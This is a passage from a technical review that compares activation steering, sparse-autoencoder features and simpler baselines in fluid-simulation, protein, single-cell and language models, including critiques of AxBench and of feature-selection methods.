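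Unsurprisingly, the features with the highest scores were hard to interpret. Some were active on one side of a boundary between layers, some in the middle of a layer, and others in scattered spots. Feature 8245 marked similar columns in two simulations at step 15, but the resemblance didn't last. The other top features behaved much the same way, and in a third simulation even the best ones showed no clear pattern. Similar-looking whorls did not reliably activate the same features.

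### Why steering looked clean and reading looked murky

The two results are compatible because steering with an average requires only a consistent overall difference between activations with and without vortices, while interpreting individual features requires each part of that difference to keep the same role.

If one feature were active while a vortex forms, another while it grows and a third while it decays, each would seem to lose its meaning from one snapshot to the next. But the difference between the group averages would contain all three features, and adding it could still produce a vortex.

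Some evidence suggests that fluid models work like this. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) studied a network that simulates flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular rhythm. They looked for pairs of features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair to shift the timing of the vortices. This closed 26.1 percent of the gap to the target timing, compared with 16.0 percent for principal components and 4.1 percent for the raw activations. Multiplying single features by a constant, or fixing their values, increased the error.

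So sparse-autoencoder features can help steer a fluid model even if each one is active for only part of a cycle. The evidence is limited, because Hu and colleagues chose their settings on the same simulation they used for the final test. The target was also just the network's own forecast shifted by eight frames, which anyone could get without steering by reading the forecast eight frames earlier or later.

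Some of the confusion may come from the autoencoder. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained several dictionaries on the same small physics networks, changing only the random starting point. When they paired the most similar features across dictionaries, only 1 to 2 percent of the pairs pointed in similar directions (a cosine above 0.7). They also note that a feature's strength can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as spin, needs at least two features. Separate features for clockwise and anticlockwise vortices would each match the enstrophy only partly.

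The choice of layer could also matter. An edit in the last block affects the output directly, while an edit in block 20 passes through twenty more blocks that might weaken or change it. Clean steering at the end of the network therefore doesn't imply that a vortex is equally easy to find or control in the middle. Neither study compared layers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The two studies differed most in their standards of proof. Fear and colleagues accepted a visible vortex in a few examples as evidence. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald expected features to keep their meaning over time and between simulations, and reported cases where the meaning changed. A stricter test might have made the effects of Fear and colleagues' steering look less clear. Kneifl and colleagues used such a test on video generators, counting how often steering made a ball roll right when it would otherwise have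 rolled left.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A useful experiment would apply both methods to the same layers, such as block 20 and the last block, and to the same simulations. At each layer, researchers would calculate a vortex direction and train several autoencoders. They would then test the directions and autoencoders on new simulations, some close to forming vortices and some far from it.

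They would also need to express the vortex direction in terms of features. Passing it directly through the autoencoder would be misleading. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed this for a language model in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* The autoencoder gave almost the same leading features for their steering vector as for a vector of zeros, because a difference between activations doesn't resemble the activations it was trained on. The autoencoder also can't represent features that the steering vector reduces. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two groups of activations separately and subtracting the results. For Walrus, this would show whether the vortex direction consists of a few features or thousands.

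The steering test should compare the full vortex direction with its largest features, random directions of the same size, the diffusion direction and a direct edit of the output. Researchers should define a vortex in advance, for example as a closed region of strong spin with low pressure at its centre, and count how often each edit produces one. They should also track the activation along the vortex direction during ordinary simulations to see whether it marks real vortices at every stage.

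| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Random directions create vortices about as often | The flow was unstable, and the steering was less specific than it looked |
| The vortex direction works in the last block but not in block 20 | The choice of layer explains much of the contrast |
| It works in both blocks but consists of many features with changing roles | Averaging hid a complicated representation |
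| A few features with stable roles do most of the work | Ranking by enstrophy missed the right features |

None of these results would show that Walrus normally relies on the direction. Showing this would require ablating the direction, with matched controls, in flows that are about to form vortices.

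## Steering protein and single-cell models

The results of steering are harder to judge by eye in protein and single-cell models than in Walrus, where Fear and colleagues could look at the flow and see whether it had a vortex. A steered protein language model outputs a string of amino acids, and nobody can tell from the string whether the protein would fold or do anything useful. A single-cell model predicts activity levels for thousands of genes, which are no easier to judge by eye. Any claim that steering worked therefore depends heavily on how the researchers scored the output.

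### Four kinds of score

The easiest score to compute is a property calculated directly from the output. A protein's hydrophobicity, for example, is the average of fixed values for its amino acids. The calculation is exact, but a chain made only of leucine would score very high and be useless as a protein.

Researchers can also use a second model to check that the output is plausible. For each structure it predicts, ESMFold gives a pTM score from 0 to 1, which estimates how accurate the predicted overall fold is. This check is only partly independent when the steered model is ESM-2, because ESMFold takes its input from a version of ESM-2. A third check is diversity, since a steered model may return nearly the same sequence every time or repeat one letter. A fourth is to make the protein or alter the cell in a laboratory and measure the result.

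The researchers evaluated the steering experiments described below, on ESM-2 and the cell model AIDO.Cell, only with computed scores. They did not make any of the proteins or alter any cells.

### Steering ESM-2

ESM-2 only fills gaps in a sequence, so steering it requires a loop. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, used this one with the smallest ESM-2:

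1. Hide a random 10 percent of the amino acids.
2. Add a steering vector to the activations at the hidden positions, in one layer.
3. Let ESM-2 finish its calculation and draw new amino acids from its predicted probabilities.
4. Repeat 30 times.

The steering vector, taken from earlier work by Huang and colleagues, is the difference between the mean activations of proteins in the top and bottom quarters for a given property. The properties steered were hydrophobicity, electric charge and the instability index, a formula that uses neighbouring pairs of amino acids to predict whether a protein will break down quickly. After each edit, the activation was rescaled to its original length, so the edit changed only its direction. At the highest strength, 0.642, the added vector was about 64 percent as long as a typical activation.

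Every round of the loop replaces some amino acids, so proteins change even without steering. To cancel this out, Hinjos and Urcelay steered 40 low-scoring proteins up and 40 high-scoring ones down, and took the difference between the two effects. By this measure, ordinary steering barely changed hydrophobicity except at the two highest strengths.

### Pulling an edited activation back

They think this happens because the edit produces activations that ESM-2 never produces on its own, which the later layers handle badly. They tried to fix this with a generative latent prior, a second network that learns what ESM-2's activations normally look like. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't assume that an activation is a sum of a few directions.

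The prior is a kind of diffusion model. During training, it receives a real activation $h$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_t = (1-t)\,h + t\,\epsilon$$

It learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - h$ from $h_t$ and $t$ alone, by minimising

$$L = \|u(h_t, t) - (\epsilon - h)\|^2$$

where $u$ is its prediction. If the prediction were perfect, one could recover the activation in a single step, since $h_t - t(\epsilon - h) = h$. In practice many activations could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the network removes the noise in small steps and ends up at a plausible one.

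To correct a steered activation, Hinjos and Urcelay mix it with noise at $t = 0.7$ and let the prior remove the noise in 20 steps. The mixture contains 30 percent of the steered activation, so part of the steering effect remains, and the prior fills in the rest using what it learned from 500 million real activations.

The table compares steering with and without this correction. Each number is the difference between the effects of steering up and steering down, measured in standard deviations of the property among natural proteins.

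| Property | Strength 0.257, uncorrected | Strength 0.257, corrected | Strength 0.642, uncorrected | Strength 0.642, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Instability index | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The correction clearly makes steering more effective, and it works with much smaller edits. It also introduces a bias. Without steering, it made proteins 1.77 standard deviations more hydrophobic than the uncorrected loop did, partly by adding leucine and valine. This has little effect on the table, because a fixed bias shifts both groups of proteins in the same direction and cancels out.

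However, uncorrected steering is a weak baseline for these three properties. All of them depend on single amino acids or neighbouring pairs, so one could raise hydrophobicity by making leucine and valine more probable in ESM-2's output. Hinjos and Urcelay did not try this, or the alternative of generating many sequences without steering and keeping those with the best scores.

### What happens to the protein

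Hinjos and Urcelay ran every generated sequence through ESMFold, which they say earlier steering studies had not done. The results were poor. Their six groups of starting proteins had average pTMs between 0.37 and 0.65, but after the loop, with no steering or correction, all six averages fell to between 0.23 and 0.32.

Steering and correction hardly changed these values, so the damage comes from the resampling. Thirty rounds that each resample 10 percent of the positions cover about 96 percent of them at least once, since $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$. Fold confidence stayed normal only until the loop had resampled about 15 percent of the protein.

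A second method, which makes a fixed number of single substitutions and favours those to which ESM-2 assigns high probability, kept proteins closer to normal but steered them weakly. With 50 substitutions, the average pTM without steering was 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the loop, and steering changed hydrophobicity about an eighth as much. A third method, which replaced only the least likely amino acids, did much worse, with 93 percent of its outputs degenerate, usually long runs of one letter.

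The correction also doesn't last. A single pass lowered the prior's loss on steered activations from 1.74 to 0.94, close to the 0.87 for unsteered ones, but that loss was measured with the same prior that made the correction. Once the loop had chosen the amino acids, ESM-2 computed new activations from the finished sequences, and these were no more typical with the correction than without it.

Steering with sparse-autoencoder features was less successful still. Hinjos and Urcelay used a method from Villegas García and Ansuini, starting from short random sequences and fixing one InterPLM feature at a chosen value. Fixing a helix feature raised the share of amino acids in a helix from 54 to 73 percent, but the correction alone, with no feature edited, gave 77 percent. The zinc-finger feature had an F1 of 0.907 as a detector, yet steering with it never produced a complete zinc finger. A zinc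 finger needs two cysteines and two histidines in the right arrangement, and pushing every position in the same way can add histidines without arranging them. The feature that best detects a concept may therefore be a poor choice for steering toward it.

The prior can also be used to interpret activations. Hinjos and Urcelay took the best single unit for each of 110 Swiss-Prot labels and measured its AUROC on new proteins. They compared the prior's neurons with InterPLM's features, the neurons in ESM-2's MLPs, and single entries of the activation vector.

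| Single unit | ESM-2, 8 million weights | ESM-2, 650 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron of the prior | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| InterPLM feature | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| MLP neuron of ESM-2 | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Entry of the activation | 0.833 | 0.872 |

The prior's neurons outperform single features, but they don't seem to contain much new information. For about 90 percent of the labels where a neuron beat the best feature in the smaller model, a combination of up to 20 features matched it.

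More surprisingly, MLP neurons beat the features in the small model, which gives Cammarata's view of neurons some support outside language. In InterPLM's own tests, features matched far more labels than neurons did. Some of this discrepancy probably comes from the scoring, because InterPLM used F1, which penalises false alarms for rare labels much more heavily than AUROC does. InterPLM also tested entries of the activation rather than MLP neurons.

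### Changing the model or its input instead

Most protein designers use methods other than activation editing to get a particular property. *Steering Generative Models for Protein Design* (Stocco, Garibbo and Ferruz, 2025) describes all methods for obtaining a desired property $y$ as attempts to get from $p(x)$, the distribution of natural proteins, to $p(x \mid y)$, the distribution of proteins with that property.

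Fine-tuning steers a model by changing its weights. In the simplest version, the designer trains the model further on a chosen set of proteins, such as one family of enzymes, and the model then generates new members of that family. This training doesn't teach the model which members are better. Reinforcement learning adds that information by scoring the model's outputs and adjusting the weights to raise the scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A related method uses pairs of proteins and trains the model to give the better one in each pair a higher probability.

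Conditioning steers a model by changing its input. ZymCTRL, for example, was trained on enzymes labelled with their standard class numbers, so a user can request a class of enzyme by entering its number. This works only for labels in the training data. Without labels, a designer can fix the amino acids that matter, such as those that bind a metal, and let a model fill in the rest.

Most of the laboratory-backed successes that Stocco and colleagues cite used reinforcement learning. They include a method that used experimental measurements to make a fluorescent protein brighter, and inhibitors of the cancer target EGFR that work at low-nanomolar concentrations. For activation steering, they cite work that used sparse-autoencoder features to steer ZymCTRL towards more active amylases, enzymes that digest starch. Enzyme activity is a harder target than charge because it can't be calculated with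 a simple formula, and a computed estimate would be much less convincing than an assay.

Steering needs no retraining, only examples with and without the property, so it is quick to try. Unlike fine-tuning, it can't teach a model anything the model doesn't already represent. Stocco and colleagues think the main obstacle to reinforcement learning in protein design is finding good scores for the properties people want. Steering also needs such scores, at least to check whether it worked. Where a good score exists, retraining and simple selection are also available, so steering is worth using only if it outperforms them.

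### Turning one immune cell into another

In cell models, researchers multiply a feature's strength and check which genes the model then predicts to be more or less active. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports such experiments on AIDO.Cell, using a TopK autoencoder trained on a small public dataset of immune cells from blood. Yanovsky's thesis project log, *Dissecting AIDO.Cell* (2026), describes what appears to be the same work in more detail.

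To name a feature, the researchers listed the genes on which it was most active and checked whether they shared a function in the Gene Ontology more often than chance would predict. A broad feature needs a longer list than a narrow one. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), one of the log's posts, gives the formula for the length:

$$\text{PR}_i = \frac{\left(\sum_j F_{ij}^2\right)^2}{\sum_j F_{ij}^4}$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on gene $j$. A feature active on one gene gets a list of one gene, and a feature equally active on 25 genes gets a list of 25, about the median length.

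About 64 percent of the features had a significant match, compared with about 34 percent of single entries of the raw activations. The features also matched more specific functions. But Yanovsky also tried independent component analysis, an older method that splits data into statistically independent parts, and its matches were almost exactly as specific. Many methods that group genes that are active together would do well on this test, because such genes often share a function. Running the test on the gene measurements themselves would show how much AIDO.Cell adds.

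Turning a viral-defence feature up and down changed gene activity in opposite directions. The affected genes fitted the feature's label, which is encouraging. The opposite effects are weaker evidence, because moderate pushes either way along most directions in the model's activations would have roughly opposite effects.

The more ambitious experiment tried to turn CD4 T cells into CD8 T cells, two kinds of immune cell with different jobs. An optimiser chose how much to multiply each feature by minimising

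$$\|z(\alpha) - \mu\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

as *Steering cell identity* (2026) explains. Here $z(\alpha)$ is the steered cell's activation, $\mu$ is the average activation of real CD8 cells, and the second term keeps most features unchanged. The optimiser chose features for killing infected cells and for related immune signals, which makes biological sense.

The steered cells moved towards the CD8 average in activation space, but the optimiser was set up to achieve that. Predicted gene activity is a better test, and by that measure the result was weak. In *Project overview* (2026), Yanovsky writes that the activity of CD8A and CD8B, the genes that give CD8 cells their name, barely changed. When he optimised predicted gene activity instead, it came much closer to that of CD8 cells, but 83 percent of the cells moved further from the CD8 average in activation space, according to *Latent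 vs. expression objective*. Claims to have changed a cell's identity should therefore specify the measure used, because a cell can look steered by one and not by the other.

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) also reports finding and steering biological processes in single-cell models. In the 2024 preprint, Schuster judged the steering by hand, so those results are hard to compare with the others.

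### Removing traces of the laboratory

Single-cell measurements differ between laboratories, machines and batches of chemicals, even for cells of the same type. If a model represents these technical differences, it may group cells by laboratory rather than by cell type.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* describes autoencoders trained on scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Some of the features correspond to biology and others to technical differences. Editing features reduced unwanted technical effects in the models' outputs while preserving the main biological signal.

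Removing batch differences between laboratories may be a better use of steering than changing a cell's type, because success is easier to define. After the edit, cells of one type from different laboratories should look more alike, while different types should stay apart. However, laboratory and cell type are often confounded. If one laboratory supplied all the kidney cells, a feature for that laboratory may also be a feature for kidneys, and removing it would remove biological information. The natural comparison is with the established methods biologists use to correct batch differences in the data.

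### Does Geneformer know which genes control which?

Biologists would like to use a steered cell model to predict what happens when they suppress a gene. To do this, the model has to represent which genes control others, not only which tend to be active together. Kendiukhov (2026) built a large catalogue of features and then tested this in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*.

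The catalogue lists 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT, covering every layer of both models. About 52 percent of the Geneformer features and 31 percent of the scGPT features matched an entry in a biological database. Features that were often active together formed groups with clear themes, such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism.

Some of the headline numbers are less informative than they seem. Kendiukhov reports that 99.8 percent of Geneformer's features are invisible to a standard linear method, meaning they don't line up with any of its top 50 directions in the same layer. But each direction can line up with at most about two features that are nearly at right angles to each other, so 50 directions could match only about 100 of a layer's 4,608 features. At least about 98 percent would have counted as invisible whatever the model had learned.

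Kendiukhov also removed 50 features from layer 11 one at a time. The typical removal changed Geneformer's predictions 2.36 times as much at genes that fitted the feature's label as at other genes. A feature gets its label from the genes on which it is most active, so removing it mainly changes the activations at those genes and should give a ratio above 1. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which he attributes to his use of placeholder values for gene activity.

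The test of regulation concerns transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. It uses data from CRISPRi, a laboratory technique that stops a cell from reading a chosen gene. The cells were K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov did the following:

1. He ran 20 of the altered cells through Geneformer and calculated the feature activations in layer 11.
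2. He compared them with those of unaltered cells and kept the features that had clearly changed.
3. He listed the 20 genes on which each of these features is strongest.
4. For transcription factors, he checked whether the lists contained more of the factor's known targets than chance would predict, using a database called TRRUST.

The last step doesn't require much overlap. If a factor has 20 known targets among 10,000 genes, a random list of 20 genes would contain 0.04 of them on average, and fewer than one in a thousand such lists would contain two.

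Suppressing 92 of 100 genes changed at least one feature, so Geneformer's activations do reflect that something has happened to the cell. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2 percent) changed a feature that matched their targets, below the 30 percent Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. If each factor had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, two or three would be expected to pass.

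One possible reason was that the autoencoder had been trained only on K562 cells, so he trained another on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. This time 5 of the 48 factors passed, but none of the five had passed before and the original three now failed, so the change looks more like noise than improvement.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents which genes are active together and which belong to the same pathway, but very little about which genes control which others. He thinks this limitation comes from the model, not the autoencoder, and suggests training future models on the effects of suppressing genes. His companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), reached a similar conclusion by examining the models' attention.

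### Other ways to read the result

The second autoencoder rules out only one explanation for the low score, a problem specific to the first autoencoder. The altered cells, the database and the definition of a match stayed the same, and any of them could have caused it.

The most important missing control is the same test without Geneformer. Kendiukhov could have listed the genes whose measured activity changed most in the same 20 cells and checked them against TRRUST. If the raw measurements also matched for only three or four factors, the test could reveal little about the model. This is quite possible, because TRRUST is incomplete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, and a link found in liver cells may not operate in leukaemia cells. Measurements of single cells are also noisy, and 20 cells are not many.

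The features may also be the wrong place to look for regulation, because each one describes the activation at a single gene, while regulation is a relation between two genes. Geneformer could combine information about a transcription factor and its target in later layers without having any feature that activates most strongly on the factor's targets. The relation might be spread over many features, or appear only when the model makes a prediction.

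A more direct test would start with a normal cell, remove a transcription factor from the input, and compare the predicted changes in other genes with those measured after CRISPRi. In *Probing regulatory logic*, Yanovsky tried something closer to this on AIDO.Cell. He steered a feature at TBX21, a transcription factor in immune cells, and measured the effect on three of its targets. Then he steered the same feature at each target and measured the effect on TBX21. If the model represented TBX21 as the cause, steering at TBX21 should have had the larger effect, but the two effects were about equal.

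This result agrees with Kendiukhov's interpretation and comes from a different model and method. But it covers only one factor and three targets, and a feature that all four genes share may be especially likely to have similar effects in both directions.

If these models mostly represent which genes occur together, steering them can still give a cell the profile of another known type, since this requires only the right combination of genes. Steering would be unreliable for predicting the effect of a drug that blocks one gene, because it would also change genes that merely accompany the blocked one. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) later steered Geneformer along features linked to cell maturation. Strengthening these features in late layers moved the model's representation of the cell towards maturity, while strengthening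 them in early layers moved it away. This shows that the features affect how mature the cell is in Geneformer's representation, but genes that shift this representation may not make a real cell mature.

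## Direct comparisons of methods on language models

Few of the studies of scientific networks compared their method with the obvious alternatives on the same task. Language-model researchers do this more often, partly because labelled text is plentiful and they can download ready-made sparse autoencoders for public models such as Google's Gemma 2. Their results are good evidence about the tools, but weaker evidence about how a tool will perform on a weather or protein model, where the concepts, outputs and alternatives differ.

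### Feature probes against ordinary probes

An ordinary probe predicts a concept from raw activations. Fitting it to sparse-autoencoder features instead might help when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable, because the probe has little to learn if one feature already marks the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes/no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page.

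They ran the texts through a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and took the activation at the last token in layer 20. For each feature probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The competing methods, which used the raw activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

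The researchers imitated how a practitioner would choose a method. For each question, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data, once with feature probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, a feature probe was picked for 14 of the 113 questions. Including feature probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC, so for some of those questions the feature probe did worse on test data than the method it replaced.

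Kantamneni and colleagues also tried harder conditions, with as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95, or up to half of the training labels flipped. The feature probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these either. On eight questions, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language. Logistic regression usually generalised better than the feature probes on these questions.

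One reason is that feature probes can pick up irrelevant features. When the question was whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", the top eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 for this question and by 0.052 for another. For a third question, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

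The overall result isn't very surprising, because the autoencoder calculates its features from the activation and so can't add information. I expect this to hold for scientific networks too, and there is some evidence that it does. Adams and colleagues found that probes on ESM-2's features and on its raw activations performed about equally well. The main difference is that many scientific quantities, such as energy or wind speed, vary continuously, while all 113 questions had two possible answers.

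### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks, which were detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to include the concept in its answers. The concepts came from descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. The benchmark covers two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer.

For each concept, the supervised methods received 144 labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 positive examples, and the model under study produced the 72 negative ones by answering ordinary instructions. The detection test also included texts made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense. For the concept of a river bank, such a text might discuss a savings bank.

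For the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers steered it. Another language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read as fluent text ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the score zero. A model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a soup recipe therefore scores zero.

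Methods that work directly with activations did best at detection. One of these is difference of means, which subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Prompting (asking the model to include the concept) did best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference of means on both tasks. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only activation method that competed with prompting and fine-tuning at steering. It trains a single direction on the labelled examples for detection and steering at once.

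The success of prompting is the result least likely to carry over to scientific models. These Gemma models were trained to follow instructions, but GraphCast doesn't take a prompt. The nearest equivalents are changes to the input, such as giving ZymCTRL the number of an enzyme class or editing the starting weather. AxBench also has no counterpart to bias correction, one of the simplest baselines for a forecast. Its standard of success is looser too, because an answer only has to include a topic naturally, while a useful storm forecast has to get the pressure right to within a few hPa.

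The result for difference of means is more relevant, because Fear and colleagues used that method to steer Walrus, and Hinjos and Urcelay used it on ESM-2. The result suggests that a researcher who already has two labelled groups should try subtracting one group's average from the other's before training an autoencoder.

AxBench also gave the methods different information. The supervised methods learned each concept from labelled examples, while the autoencoder had only a feature and its description. That description is based on texts that activate the feature, so it may be wrong about the effect of strengthening the feature.

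### Choosing features by their effect on the output

In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied that autoencoders are good for steering if one selects the right features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), they argued that some features mainly capture patterns in the model's input, while others have an effect on its output that people can understand. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that Arad and colleagues scored features for both properties and found that features rarely score high on both. A feature chosen for the texts that activate it will therefore often be poor for steering.

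In a second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) reported much better results for autoencoders on AxBench's steering test after changing several things at once.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Automatic descriptions of features | Tags that users gave to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball" |
| Choice of features | Features from the Gemma Scope lists | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, after filtering by effect on output |
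| Choice of strength | Five instructions to choose it, five to test it | Separately for each feature, with cross-validation on 20 instructions |
| Steering result for autoencoders | Well behind fine-tuning | Close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but below prompting |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, although Wu and colleagues' own description suggests that they chose a strength for each concept.

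The new results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". The LoRA score comes from AxBench and was measured on AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange ones. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the tags are simpler, so LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same concepts. Keeping only the 50 best matches also selects concepts that the dictionary represents well, and someone who needs one particular concept may find no good feature for it.

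The study shows that bad labels explain part of the earlier failure. Most of the gap between feature steering and prompting disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answers included the concept. Removing the filter based on output effects made only a modest difference, so the better labels seem to account for most of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for everyday control.

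Protein researchers already label features in a similar way, by matching them to Swiss-Prot annotations. Their labels may therefore be better than AxBench's, but a well-labeled feature can still steer poorly, as InterPLM's zinc-finger feature showed.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are suited to discovering unknown concepts but not to acting on known ones. The two benchmarks largely support the second half of this claim, because both supplied the concept in advance and simpler methods did better on both. They provide almost no evidence about the first half. A researcher who doesn't yet know which concept to look for has no labelled examples, and so can't fit a probe or calculate a difference of means.

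Discovery is hard to score for the same reason, since nobody has a list of the right answers. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to testing it when they used autoencoder features to look for mislabelled examples and misleading correlations in their datasets. The features looked promising at first, but simple methods without an autoencoder then gave similar results.

GraphCast's sea-ice feature better illustrates what Peng and colleagues have in mind, because MacMillan and Ouellette found it without any labels. But they didn't check whether an older unsupervised method would have found it too, such as independent component analysis, which gave equally specific matches on AIDO.Cell. So the case for using autoencoders for discovery rests more on the lack of supervised competitors than on evidence that they outperform other unsupervised methods.

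### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well automatic labels predicted which new texts would activate each feature. To measure utility, they steered the models with 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the answers as in AxBench.

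Kendall's rank coefficient compares the dictionaries in pairs. It is 1 if the more interpretable dictionary always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. Here it was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. Interpretability is therefore a weak guide to how well a dictionary steers. The relation was strongest (0.54) in the sparsest dictionaries, with about 50 active features, and was close to zero or negative in those with 520 or more.

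This comparison is between whole dictionaries. It doesn't test whether the more readable features within one dictionary steer a model better, which a researcher needs to know when choosing a feature.

To choose features, Wang and colleagues proposed strengthening each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes. They kept the features that changed it most in either direction. The table gives average steering scores on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2 and includes their own test of Arad and colleagues' selection method.

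| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by Arad and colleagues' output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score raised the results by 71 to 80 percent, which supports Arad and colleagues' main point. Wang and colleagues' new method added another 41, 37 and 13 percent in the three models. Their headline figure is an average improvement of 52.52 percent, which these averages don't reproduce. Their method may also have had an unfair advantage, because they tried several groups of high-ranking features and kept the group that steered best.

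All of these scores are low. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.399 means that at least 60 percent of the steered answers scored zero. Even with carefully selected features, the steered answers usually failed on at least one of the three ratings.

Wang and colleagues also claim that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes once one selects good features. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.069 between a dictionary's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection. But the gain differs from the final score. If selection had improved every dictionary's score by 80 percent, the gain would have had no relation to interpretability, but the dictionaries would have kept the same ranking, and the original correlation of 0.298 between interpretability and steering would not have changed.

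### Features that predict an output without changing it

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show why correlations between features and outputs can be a poor guide to interventions. In their example, two numbers in an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing that number has no effect on the output. They prove that such correlations generally can't determine even the direction of an edit's effect if the edit moves the activation in a way that ordinary inputs never do.

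Their alternative is to use the network's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each number in the activation changes. If $\Delta$ is the planned edit and $F$ the output, the estimated effect is the average over inputs of

$$\Delta \cdot \nabla F$$

For instance, if the gradient is (0.2, −0.1) and the edit adds (1, 0), the output should rise by 0.2. Calculating the gradient takes one backward pass through the network per input, the same operation that training uses.

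Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches in four language models on eleven tasks, including naming capital cities and subtracting numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. For a typical feature, the gradient's estimate was 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the probe's. When they steered with small steps, the measured effects almost exactly matched the gradient's estimates.

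They also removed features one at a time. The gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe did worse than random guessing, which would get 50 percent, partly because of the scoring. It read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted this as wrong.

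Ranking features by a statistical importance test can be misleading. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the test ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, but the broader results agree with it. In 28 comparisons, the gradient identified the feature with the largest steering effect 16 times, the importance test 3 times and the probe once.

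This method should carry over well to science, because most scientific networks can provide gradients. A researcher could choose one number from a GraphCast forecast, such as a storm's central pressure, and rank all 4,096 features by their estimated effect on it. But the estimate is reliable only for small edits. In the language models, it became unreliable for most features at five times their highest normal activation. Repeating an edit over 40 forecast steps could also make the estimate unreliable, so the researcher would still have to run the full forecast to check the most promising features.

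### When the same edit has different effects

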